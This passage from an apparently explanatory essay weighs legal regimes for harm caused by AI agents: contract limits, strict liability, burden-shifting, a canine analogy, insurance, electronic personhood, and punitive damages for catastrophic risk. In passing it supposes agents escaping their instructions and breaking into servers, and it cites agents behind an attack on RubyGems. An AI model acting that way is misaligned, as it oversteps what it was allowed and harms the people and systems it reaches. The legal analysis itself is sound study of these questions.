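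Several laws limit these terms. Singapore restricts unfair ones, and the EU's new product directive prevents manufacturers from using contracts to escape liability to injured people. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act* has a section on "unconscionable liability limitations". These restrictions make the most sense for consumers, since a large bank that accepts more risk for a lower price probably understands the trade-off.

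An agent can also make contracts that its user regrets. Most American states recognise contracts made by "electronic agents" even if no person reviewed them. In *Quoine v B2C2*, a Singapore case, a glitch led trading programs to exchange cryptocurrencies at about 250 times the market rate. To decide whether one side knew of the mistake, the majority asked what its programmer had known when writing the program, and it upheld the trades. One judge preferred to ask whether a reasonable trader would have seen an obvious mistake. His test seems better suited to AI agents, because their builders often do not know what trades the agents will make, but it gives traders less certainty that a deal will be upheld.

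### Strict liability and other proposals

Under negligence rules, the victim bears the loss if everyone took reasonable care. Strict liability would instead make the developer, builder or deployer pay, however careful it had been. The classic example is *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), in which water escaped from a reservoir and flooded a neighbour's mine. Some members of the Singapore working group saw a useful analogy with an agent that escapes its instructions, while others were reluctant to group agents with dangerous things.

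In one version the group considered, Z could claim from any of several defined companies, which would then divide the cost among themselves. That would spare victims the most expensive part of the dispute. The group worried about open-ended liability, since an agent can cause more kinds of harm than a reservoir can. Liability could be limited by capping damages, by covering only high-risk uses, or by covering only victims within one or two steps of the agent's action.

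Strict liability would give companies a reason to test their agents, because testing reduces how often they have to pay for accidents. Suppose €10,000 of testing reduces the annual chance of a €1 million accident from 5% to 3%. The company's expected payments fall from €50,000 to €30,000, so the testing is worthwhile. The Business Times overlooks this when it objects that strict liability would remove the incentive to test because careful and careless companies would pay the same amount for an accident. The objection is stronger for users, because if the builder always pays, Alice has less reason to tell her agent to ask before doing anything drastic.

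Reversing the burden of proof is a more modest change. Company Y has the agent's logs and Z doesn't, so the law could presume that Y was careless, or that its carelessness caused the loss, unless Y shows otherwise. This is probably the best remedy when the evidence exists but the victim can't obtain it. It also gives companies a good reason to keep records. But it doesn't help when the records show that everyone was careful, or when nobody knows whose agent it was.

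The law on dogs offers a compromise between negligence and strict liability. Under the traditional common-law rule, an owner who knows that a dog is dangerous is strictly liable for the harm it does; otherwise, the victim must prove negligence. Many American states now make owners liable for the first bite too. A "canine" framework would treat an AI agent similarly, as something that acts on its own but remains its keeper's responsibility.

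This has the advantage that courts already know how to deal with a keeper who couldn't predict what the animal would do. However, a dog's owner usually knows the dog better than anyone else, whereas the developer and builder know more than Alice about how her agent behaves. An agent can also have thousands of identical copies, unlike a dog. If one copy breaks into a server, the builder has been warned about all of them, and the knowledge rule should apply to the builder from then on. Whether Alice should count as warned is less clear, since she may never have heard about the break-in.

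Compulsory insurance, which many countries already require for cars, would help cover damages when a small builder may have no money to pay them. Insurers could also charge less for agents with good safeguards and refuse to cover the worst, which would give builders a reason to improve safeguards before any harm occurred. But insurers have little claims history for agents, and they normally rely on accidents being largely independent, while a flaw in one popular model could produce thousands of claims on the same day. Insurance also can't pay for harm by an untraced agent without a common fund, like those some countries have for victims of uninsured or unidentified drivers.

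Some people have suggested making AI systems legal persons. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider "electronic persons" status for the most sophisticated autonomous robots, and more than 150 experts later signed an open letter opposing the idea. Companies are legal persons without being moral ones, so agents' inability to deserve blame is not a decisive objection. But victims couldn't recover any money from an agent with no assets, and a builder could use the agent to avoid liability, as Air Canada seemed to be trying to do. If the law required somebody to fund or insure the agent, victims could be paid, but requiring the builder to be insured would achieve the same thing without creating a new legal person.

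### Harm too large for anyone to pay for

Damages deter a company only up to the amount it can pay. Suppose a developer with €10 billion in assets runs a 1-in-1,000 risk each year of causing a €1 trillion disaster. The expected harm is €1 billion a year, but the developer can lose at most €10 billion, so its expected liability is €10 million a year. A precaution that costs €50 million and halves the risk would reduce the expected harm by €500 million a year but the developer's expected liability by only €5 million, so a developer that cared only about its own liability would not take it.

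Strict liability doesn't solve this, because the disaster would bankrupt the developer whichever rule applies. Compulsory insurance pays only up to the policy limit, and no insurer would cover €1 trillion. If the disaster is severe enough, there may be no functioning court to hear the claims.

Courts can't collect damages that a developer can't pay after a catastrophe. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes that they collect the money beforehand, by awarding punitive damages, which go beyond compensating the victim, in smaller cases that came close to something much worse. In the example, the developer could never pay for €990 billion of the harm, which averages €990 million a year. If five smaller accidents a year reveal the same danger and end in a judgment, each should carry €198 million in punitive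 damages. The €50 million precaution then becomes worthwhile, provided it also reduces those accidents or the damages they attract.

That condition matters because a developer could save money by preventing the small accidents without reducing the larger danger. Weil would therefore increase the award where the measures that prevent the smaller harm would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. He would also require insurance so that developers can pay the awards.

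American law would have to change considerably. Courts generally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court has indicated that awards of ten or more times the ordinary damages will rarely be constitutional. If each small accident in the example did €1 million of damage, the punitive award would be 198 times that. The Court has also ruled that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant directly for harm to people outside the case, and most of the potential victims Weil has in mind have not been harmed. Part of the Court's concern was that defendants should have fair warning of such awards. A statute could give companies that warning, but it might not be enough.

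The calculation also depends on the annual chance of disaster, which nobody knows. If it is 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, the right award falls from €198 million to about €2 million. Experts disagree about catastrophic risk by at least that much, and a jury would have to choose between them. Courts now in effect set the chance at zero, which is probably a worse estimate than the one a jury would choose.

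A more practical problem is that Weil's proposal only works if someone can trace the near misses. Outsiders had to work out that OpenAI's agents were behind the attack on RubyGems. A developer facing €198 million in damages for a minor accident would have a strong reason not to search its logs for others. The law would therefore also have to require developers to report incidents and impose serious penalties for hiding them. Even then, punitive damages would do nothing about a danger that comes without warning. A regulator deciding whether to allow a model's release would be just as uncertain about the probability of disaster, but could at least act before the first accident.
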